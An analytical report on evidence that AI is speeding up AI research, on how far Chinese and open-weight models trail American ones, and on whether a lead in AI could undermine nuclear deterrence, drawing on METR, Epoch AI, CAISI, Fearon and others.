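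The index also covers only some of the work AI might be needed for. Most of its tests have clear goals and checkable answers, and Cunningham and colleagues think that progress could accelerate in such "narrow" abilities while broader ones lag. For instance, an AI can get quick feedback on whether it has optimised code successfully, but not on whether it has chosen a scientific question that matters. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder.

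### Why more code is not the same as faster progress

Anthropic reported that its average engineer added about eight times as many lines of code to the company's software each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said the amount of text its models generated per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the increase in code written overstates how much research has sped up, though some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers spend half their time coding and the other half on work that AI doesn't speed up, making coding ten times faster cuts a 100-hour project to 55 hours. Research then goes 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double the pace.

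If each piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, code output could not more than double either. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now write code they would not have bothered with before. A commenter on Kwa's post describes how this can happen in a software business, where easier coding lets a team test more product ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

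Even a real increase in researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by a much smaller factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows this by working backwards from METR's estimate. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.

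The required speedup then rises, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra guesses that by November 2026 researchers at Anthropic needed to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days to work for every calendar day, which is far better than giving each one nine assistants. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the gain at about twelvefold.

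That agreement offers limited reassurance. The tenfold figure depends on the weight given to experiments. If labour counted for only a third of research effort, Cotra's range of four to nine times would become 8 to 27 times. Staff estimates are also poor evidence. Technical workers in a METR survey put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at about four times in the spring. One influential trial with early-2025 tools found that AI had made experienced programmers less productive. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it difficult to answer such questions accurately.

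Cotra's reasoning shows how METR's result can be right despite the failures of unaided agents. A tenfold gain for researchers who still choose the questions only about doubles progress. If AI also chose the questions, human work would no longer limit progress, but experiments would still need chips.

### Whether chips or ideas hold research back

Economists measure the second constraint with the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. If researchers and chips are good substitutes, a million AI researchers could make up for scarce chips by designing smaller or cleverer experiments. If the elasticity is close to zero, extra researchers achieve almost nothing once every chip is in use, just as extra drivers achieve almost nothing once every lorry has a driver.

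Whitfill and Wu made a first attempt to estimate how readily research labour can substitute for compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They looked at how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Their basic model indicates that the two are strong substitutes, so software could keep improving itself without many more chips. Their alternative model, which accounts for the growing compute needs of frontier experiments, gives an elasticity of substitution of about zero, meaning that labour can hardly replace compute at all. The result therefore depends on the model, and the limited data on compute and wages don't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu propose controlled trials in which companies would vary the labour and compute available to different teams.

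Training compute may also limit what good ideas can achieve. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for large models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a new algorithm is useful only if the company has enough compute to exploit it. Automated researchers could then produce many excellent designs, but capability would stagnate until more chips arrived. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because those were the models they were building, and they might find others if compute stopped growing.

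People can also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which better AI contributes to research. It can make AI workers more efficient, so that the same chips run more of them, or it can enable them to do tasks that only people could do before. Adding more AI workers helps less and less if a necessary task still requires a human. The paper's model leaves out limits on experiments and training compute, so even a result in favour of an intelligence explosion would not show that one is possible with existing chips.

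Some constraints may loosen, because better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. But Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than improvements in software, and power supplies or capital may limit it. Local opposition is already a factor, and contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

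### What forecasters make of it

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in response to METR's findings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. The extra 0.7 comes from taking about 80% of METR's extra 0.9. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

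All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Several methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising research, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only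 1.2-fold in May.

Several of these results use METR's estimate or the same company's internal figures, so an error in either would shift them together. The February date also comes from a small and unusual set of model runs, and Lifland and colleagues could not firmly explain why the rest had been wrong. Their forecast is a serious warning from people who follow the subject closely, but it rests mostly on one investigation of one company.

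Other forecasts from the past year and a half differ widely. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

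### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues offer the most useful way to estimate e from this evidence. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company added no chips or staff, which is the same as asking whether e is above zero.

Economists have found in industries from agriculture to semiconductors that steady progress needs ever more research effort, and Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) found the same for software. In their calculation, Cunningham and colleagues take both research effort and algorithmic efficiency to have roughly tripled each year, so each 1% of extra effort has produced about 1% of extra efficiency. Raising Epoch's index by one point requires about 15% more efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

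Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain in productivity over those 16 points works out at about 9% a point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain from each point has been rising.

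The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, which nobody outside the companies knows well. Their paper also includes an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms have improved tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. If he is right, the same growth in effort has produced about twice as much progress, and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% return is enough.

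The estimate also depends on when the recent gains came. Cotra's tenfold gain in labour amounts to about 8% a point if it built up over the whole year in which Anthropic's models gained 29 points, or about 17% if nearly all of it came in the last six months. The rise in AI's contribution from 1.2 times in May to 1.7 times in November suggests that much of it came late. But labour is only part of research effort, and if experiments count for half, these figures fall to about 4% and 8%.

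The table converts these possibilities into values of e, assuming that doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery. If effort has weaker returns, every value moves towards zero but keeps its sign.

| Gain in research effort per index point | e if algorithms have improved threefold a year | e if algorithms have improved tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (tenfold labour gain over a year, experiments count for half) | −0.7 | −0.2 |
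| 9% (estimate by Cunningham and colleagues) | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 17% (tenfold labour gain in six months, labour only) | about 0 | +0.6 |

The evidence is therefore consistent with values of e from about −0.7 to +0.6, and a strict shortage of compute for experiments could make it even lower. Values somewhat below zero fit the central estimate best, but the uncertainty is too great to rule out that the loop already sustains itself. If chips and staff stayed fixed, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take about 60% longer than the one before at the bottom of that range, and about a third less time at the top. The value of e is also likely to change. It could rise as AI takes over more of the work that people still do, and fall once AI has used up the improvements that are easiest to find and check.

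## How followers catch up, and how far behind they are now

If AI is speeding up research at the leading American companies, Chinese companies should be falling further behind, unless their own research is speeding up too or they are copying faster. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones, and much of that spread comes from the choice of test.

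### How researchers compute a lag

Researchers measure how far behind a follower is by finding when the leader's best model first matched the follower's current best score on a broad set of tests. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. An American model first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, leaving a capability gap of nearly 8 points.

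Between the follower's releases, its lag grows by a day every day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. When Moonshot published the weights (trained parameters) of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out. Averaging the lag over many days therefore gives a higher figure than measuring it on release day.

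Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while American companies keep their best models closed, so many researchers measure the lag between open and closed models instead of the lag between countries. The two lags are similar but not identical. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi.

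News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford University's figure of 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% for October. These percentages make the gap sound smaller than it is. Eight points on Epoch's index is only 5% of the leader's score, but it is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

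### Why the measurements disagree

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones. The lag was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the closed frontier from January to May 2026. That estimate counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag rises to six months. The six-month figure fits Epoch's other data better, since the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 and the average gap of 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress at that pace.

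The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, reported a longer lag. CAISI (2026) found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and performed like GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

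Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's model matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. The table lists these government results alongside scores on Artificial Analysis's general indices. The first two index results come from an online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the third comes from Raschka.

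| Model | Months behind on a general index | Months behind in government tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 | 8 (CAISI, overall) |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 | 6 (CAISI, overall), 4 (CAISI, cyber) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | 2.1 | 4 to 5 (AISI, cyber) |

One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Epoch thinks makers of open models probably optimise harder for public tests, and warns that this may make its own estimate too short.

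Tests that the leading models have nearly solved also make the lag look shorter, because the leader has little room left to improve and a follower can match its score while remaining far behind on harder work. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, GLM-5.2 got 97.8% right and Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, got 95.0%. On a private CAISI test that requires models to rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

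CAISI handles this with a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. A task that every model solves then has little influence on the ranking. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

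Even a short lag can leave a model unable to do a job that the leading models can do. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which models tried to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code, whereas the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

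All these methods compare public releases, so they also miss the time companies keep models private. The true lag is the measured lag, plus the time the leader kept its model back, minus the time the follower kept back its own. If an American company used a model privately for four months before release and a Chinese company waited one month, a measured lag of three months would mean a true lag of six. Raschka and Epoch both warn that leading companies may have better models than they release.

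### The trend from 2024 to 2026

On the tracker's general index, the lag of open models peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a similar trend and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days using a related index.

Dborin did not believe the forecast. When he repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed just under five months for the whole period.

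Other measures differ on whether the gap is shrinking. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that AISI found the lag in cyber capabilities fell from between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months by July 2026, and AISI thinks it has stayed roughly the same since. *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026.

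These figures show no clear trend of followers catching up or falling further behind. Over the same period, though, progress at Epoch's frontier sped up from 6 points a year with the older kind of model to 14 a year once companies had built "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. A seven-month lag used to mean a gap of 3.5 points and now means about 8. So faster progress has already widened the capability gap once, without lengthening the lag.

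Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the most optimistic picture for followers, though Mozilla campaigns for open AI. It uses METR's measure of the longest tasks, in hours of human work, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. But the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Dborin's missed date is a good reason not to rely on such a projection.

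### The channels of catching up

Followers can learn from the leader instead of discovering everything themselves. They can do this in several ways, some of which depend on the leader continuing to release its models.

Published research is the most open way for followers to learn, but they also get hints from other companies' products, even when the methods are secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without fully explaining how it had trained them. DeepSeek's R1 matched the September frontier 130 days later, and DeepSeek published its method. If the leader stopped releasing models, followers would still have papers from universities and from one another, but they would no longer see which approaches had worked for the leader. They would lose more if the leader's own AI were producing most of the new ideas, because nobody outside would read them.

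Open weights help China catch up less than one might expect, because the leading American companies don't publish theirs. Chinese developers mainly use open weights to learn from one another, and American companies can study the models they publish too. If the leader stopped releasing models, it would hardly affect this learning.

Such a decision would hinder distillation most, because a company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers needs access to that model, which it usually gets by paying or by disguising who is asking. *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes unauthorised distillation as one way Chinese developers get round their shortage of compute, and covers the think tank's proposals for stopping it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that federal agencies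 have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the companies' efficiency.

If the leader withdrew its models, followers could keep the answers they had already collected, but these would soon be out of date. Even now, followers cannot start distilling a model until the leader releases it, so each month that the leader keeps it private delays those who rely on copying.

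Theft would still work against a leader that released nothing, and would be worth much more. A follower that stole the weights of the leader's best model would catch up that day, but it would still need enough chips to run the model and the leader's methods to build the next one. Stolen methods might be more useful in the long run, because they could improve every later model. This is why Schmidt's trailing player begins with theft and why his assumption of perfect security is so important.

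Researchers who change jobs take methods with them. This would continue even if releases stopped, unless the leader's government restricted where its scientists could work. Job changes probably spread ideas more among American companies than from the United States to China, and China also trains many researchers of its own. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai, for example. If AI systems took over most research, employees might understand less about how the newest model worked and have less to pass on.

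Falling costs help every follower. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, about 0.04 cents. If training costs fell as fast, a follower six months behind would pay a little over a quarter of what the leader paid to reach the same level.

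Epoch's estimates also suggest that followers can train comparable models with much less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about an eleventh of the compute used to train GPT-5, which was then less than six months old, and scored about 2 points lower. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and distillation may account for some of the saving. Training costs would keep falling if the leader stopped releasing models, but a follower would not benefit from improvements the leader kept secret.

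### What keeps followers behind

Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the large AI computing clusters in Epoch AI's data, and China had 15%. The data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips and are now a year and a half old, but American export controls have continued to limit what China can buy. CNAS experts argue that the deficit makes it harder for China to compete on equal terms. They criticised the decision to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, and want tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which would limit Chinese production for years.

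A simple calculation shows how much of the lag this could explain. Suppose the follower knows everything the leader knows but has a fifth of its compute. It can match the leader's current model once additional chips and better algorithms have together increased its effective compute fivefold. Worldwide AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, and estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year. If both countries' compute grows at the worldwide rate, their effective compute grows 10- to 33-fold a year, and the follower needs about 5.5 to 8.5 months to catch up to that model.

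That is about as long as the lags in the stricter tests, so unequal compute might explain nearly all of them. The agreement could be a coincidence, since national totals are a poor guide to how many chips one company can use for one model. If tighter controls doubled the American advantage from fivefold to tenfold, the same calculation suggests the lag would grow to between 8 and 12 months. Ahmed put the lag at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026), citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese companies.

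Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could also pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback. A company that gives its weights away sees little of how people use them on their own computers. This advantage resembles the network effect that Schmidt describes.

Secrecy has the least visible effect. A leader that keeps its best model internal can use it to speed up its own research for months before followers can buy access to the model, distil it or even learn what it can do. As the model becomes more useful for research, the leader has more reason to delay releasing it, although it loses revenue while it waits.

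### Evidence for or against a permanent lead

The claim that a follower will eventually be unable to catch up is about a time when AI does most of the research, so the current lag of two to eight months does not refute it. By then the leader may also have blocked several of the ways followers now catch up.

How the lag changes as AI takes over more research would be better evidence than how long it is now. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, which gives a rough standard for judging the change. If the American pace doubled and Chinese companies' lag on private tests stayed the same, the capability gap would double. If the lag halved instead, the gap would stay the same, and link 2 would look weak.

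If the lag grew while the leader's advantage in compute did not, that would be stronger evidence for a permanent lead, because it would mean the leader was learning faster than its ideas were spreading. The results so far lean slightly the other way, since CAISI's figure for the lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. But that compares only two models from different companies, and both came out before METR's investigation at Anthropic.

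Anthropic's American rivals provide a cleaner test, because export controls don't keep chips from them and they hire from the same pool of researchers. If one American company steadily increased its lead over the others as it automated its research, unequal access to chips would be a much less likely explanation. That company would also threaten the other American companies before it threatened China.

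Released models could stay a few months apart while the leader's private models get further ahead. That pattern would matter most, and the public data might not show it. To detect it, outsiders would need to know when each company finished its best internal model and how well that model performed.

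## Whether a lead in AI would give dominance over a nuclear-armed rival

A country whose private models pulled far ahead of its rival's would at first have only better software. The third link in Schmidt's argument is that the country would use this software to gain and keep enough power to get its way even against a nuclear-armed rival. To have such a decisive strategic advantage over China, the United States would need to stop China from destroying American cities in retaliation, or make that threat useless.

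Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Their examples of what could give a state subnuclear dominance include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. It is also what Schmidt's trailing player fears when he says that the leader could destroy him.

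In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out the conditions needed for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to increase too quickly for rivals to keep up with their own projects, and the increase would have to undermine nuclear deterrents. Rivals would also have to miss the danger until it was too late to interfere. Katzke and Futerman grant these conditions in order to criticise the case for racing, without arguing that they hold, so their paper is useful as a checklist but not as evidence for link 3.

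### The case that months could be decisive

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

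He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, consistent with his statement that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's in the Gulf War. But a six-month lead would equal only five years. For six months to reproduce the Gulf War gap, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual, and factories would have to produce the weapons and soldiers learn to use them at the same pace. The comparison also leaves out nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have.

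Aschenbrenner's claim about "mere months" therefore needs a different argument. He suggests that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. The first superintelligent systems might then be enough to give the leader dominance before it had deployed them widely. They might shut down older militaries by hacking, threaten every opposing leader with small drones, or help design biological weapons. He qualifies this with "perhaps", and in this passage he does not estimate how long the drones or biological weapons would take to produce.

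### Four routes past a nuclear deterrent

A country that wants to strike first and escape retaliation has to destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons. It knows where the missile silos are, but submarines and truck-mounted missile launchers are much harder to destroy because they move and hide.

Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could locate even the quietest of today's submarines, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could sneak into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a plan that uses mostly known technology. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's surface wake. In clear skies, laser satellites could find even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because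 the satellites would keep losing it. The radar satellites could also look for mobile launchers on land. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a radar network in 2028.

Missile defence would have to stop any warheads that survived the first strike. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Suppose that 100 warheads survive and that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. Firing nine interceptors at each warhead would take 900 interceptors and give about a 93% chance of stopping all 100 warheads. If each warhead came with ten decoys that looked just like it, the same defence would take 9,900 interceptors. Pimpale thinks AI could make such numbers affordable, with thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

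Aschenbrenner's example of good missile defence is an Iranian attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. That was a great success against conventional weapons, but the same success rate would have let about three nuclear missiles through if all of them had carried nuclear warheads.

The quickest route to dominance would be a cyberattack on the networks that carry launch orders, or on the weapons themselves. Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a cyberweapon needs only a computer, unlike a nuclear weapon, which needs enriched uranium or plutonium. He thinks AI is unlikely to be able to hack a country's early-warning systems outright, but expects that it could confuse or delay them. A short delay might matter a great deal because leaders need, by his estimate, at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, and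 missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten.

The last route to dominance is economic. Aschenbrenner thinks automated labour could raise growth to tens of percent a year, so that within a decade the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals'. But six months of such growth would not add very much. If the leader's economy grew at 30% a year and the follower's at 3%, the leader would gain about 12% on the follower in six months. If the follower then grew equally fast, the leader's advantage would stay at 12%. A six-month lead would give a far larger advantage if the number of robots and factories doubled every month, as in the fastest industrial explosions that forecasters discuss.

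Wealth alone doesn't disarm a nuclear-armed rival either. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview with two security researchers, points out that the United States is 15 times as wealthy as Russia but cannot dictate to it, because Russia can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. Economic growth would matter mainly because it would help pay for the satellites and interceptors that the other routes require.

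### Why Fearon expects the deterrent to survive

James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist known for his theory of why states go to war, gave the most detailed reply to such claims in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that people misunderstand what nuclear weapons changed, and that their destructive power matters less than a country's ability to use them on enemy cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

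To undo nuclear deterrence, AI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time, which would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only 37%.

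An attacker could improve those odds with backups. Fearon's deeper objection is that nobody could know the odds. AI could learn to run a national air-traffic system from experience, but no country can rehearse destroying another country's nuclear forces. An attacker could only run simulations, which depend on assumptions it can't test. A superintelligent adviser might correctly estimate a 99% chance of success, but the president would have to risk American cities on an estimate that nobody could verify.

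Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, makes a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). A disarming strike would require sensor fusion, the combining of readings from many sensors into a single picture of where things are. As Fearon explains it, Geist draws on theoretical computer science to argue that no computer can do the sensor fusion such a strike needs, because too much information is missing and the problem is too complex. The follower can also make the problem harder at any time by adding decoys.

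Geist's argument is strongest against the idea that a cleverer AI could find every submarine with today's sensors. It is weaker against Pimpale's plan, which would use new sensors to collect much of the missing information. Proofs that a problem is intractable also tend to concern exact answers in the hardest cases, and an attacker might need only an approximation. It would have to be a very good one, though, because a single missed submarine can carry enough warheads to devastate a country.

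Fearon lists many ways for a follower to respond, several of which need no advanced AI. A general can choose between plans by flipping a coin in private, so that an AI can't predict the choice before the order goes out. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, China could put its missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where American anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. China could also disconnect its nuclear systems from other networks, encrypt its launch orders with codes from printed random tables, and program missiles before launch so that they needed no further contact.

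Missile defence would not stop bombs that arrive some other way. A country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities or leave weapons on the seabed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

These responses cost little, but some are very dangerous. Nobody can call back a missile they cannot contact. If the United States found a Chinese nuclear bomb hidden in Chicago, it might well regard this as an act of war. So the follower could probably keep its deterrent, but with a higher risk of nuclear war by accident or panic. Fearon accepts that new arms racing would bring such dangers.

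Fearon also accepts that some imaginable AIs would defeat every precaution. If an AI could brainwash the officers who control the weapons, for example, disconnecting the computers would not help, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems. He compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. That is a fair complaint about how people argue, but it doesn't show that such an AI is impossible. His conclusion that AGI "will not" undo the nuclear revolution is stronger than his arguments, which mostly show that it is unlikely to.

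### Bidding in risk

Even a leader in AI that could not disarm its rival might hope to coerce it. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed serious conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result, into auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. The researchers Winter-Levy and Lalwani took a similar view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where they spoke of a "balance of nerves". Lalwani said that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides could inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation.

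The auction favours a follower defending its independence, because it would normally care more about keeping that independence than the leader cares about taking it away. But the risk of nuclear war each side will bid also depends on how much damage it expects. Suppose the follower would run a 10% risk to avoid subordination, and the leader would accept an average loss of 0.2 cities to impose it. If the follower can destroy 50 cities, the leader will run only a 0.4% risk. If AI reduces the threat to five cities, the leader will run a 4% risk, which still loses. The leader wins if the follower can destroy only one city, because it will then run a 20% risk.

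Real governments don't calculate like this, and the prospect of losing even one city might deter any American president. Katzke and Futerman think the United States would not accept such a loss even to win an all-out war with China. Still, the example shows why the country leading in AI might gain a good deal of leverage without a perfect first strike or shield. Fearon replies that the follower would notice its deterrent weakening and repair it, so his argument depends on how quickly the follower could make the repair.

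### Whether the follower could adapt in time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that nuclear weapons would only give a state time to strengthen its forces, and that it would not do so fast enough without a comparable AI industry. Pimpale gives an economic reason. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the follower can afford to keep building missiles, but the advantage passes to the leader if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000.

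This example is more favourable to the leader than Pimpale's own forecast. Interceptors become a hundred times cheaper in the example, but he predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. With a tenfold reduction, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile, and the leader would need several interceptors for each missile.

Even a tenfold cut in costs looks hard to reach by automating office work alone. At the two American rocket companies Pimpale examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration make up 50–70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing, which he thinks is possible. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although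 its components may cost only a few thousand.

Pimpale's estimate of how long a disarming strike would take to prepare is a bigger problem for Schmidt's scenario. In the longer version of the argument, he thinks the leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. A follower six months behind would reach the leader's starting level within six months, and would then have at least 18 months to use that AI before the strike was ready. Its AI would still be behind the leader's, but it would need to save only some of its weapons, while the leader would have to stop nearly all of them. Pimpale agrees that maintaining the ability to retaliate is much easier than defending against retaliation.

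Slow institutions could make the country behind in AI more vulnerable. In *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, so that it makes a century's progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines. Before the last one went on its first deployment, sensing would be 50 years ahead of what its designers expected it to face by the end of its service life. No navy could replace its submarines fast enough to keep up.

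But the leader's institutions are slow too. Pruet and colleagues interviewed Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who said that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared them to a person with a feast on the table and a jaw wired shut. A navy that takes ten years to buy a submarine will not deploy thousands of underwater drones in six months, even if an AI has designed a good one.

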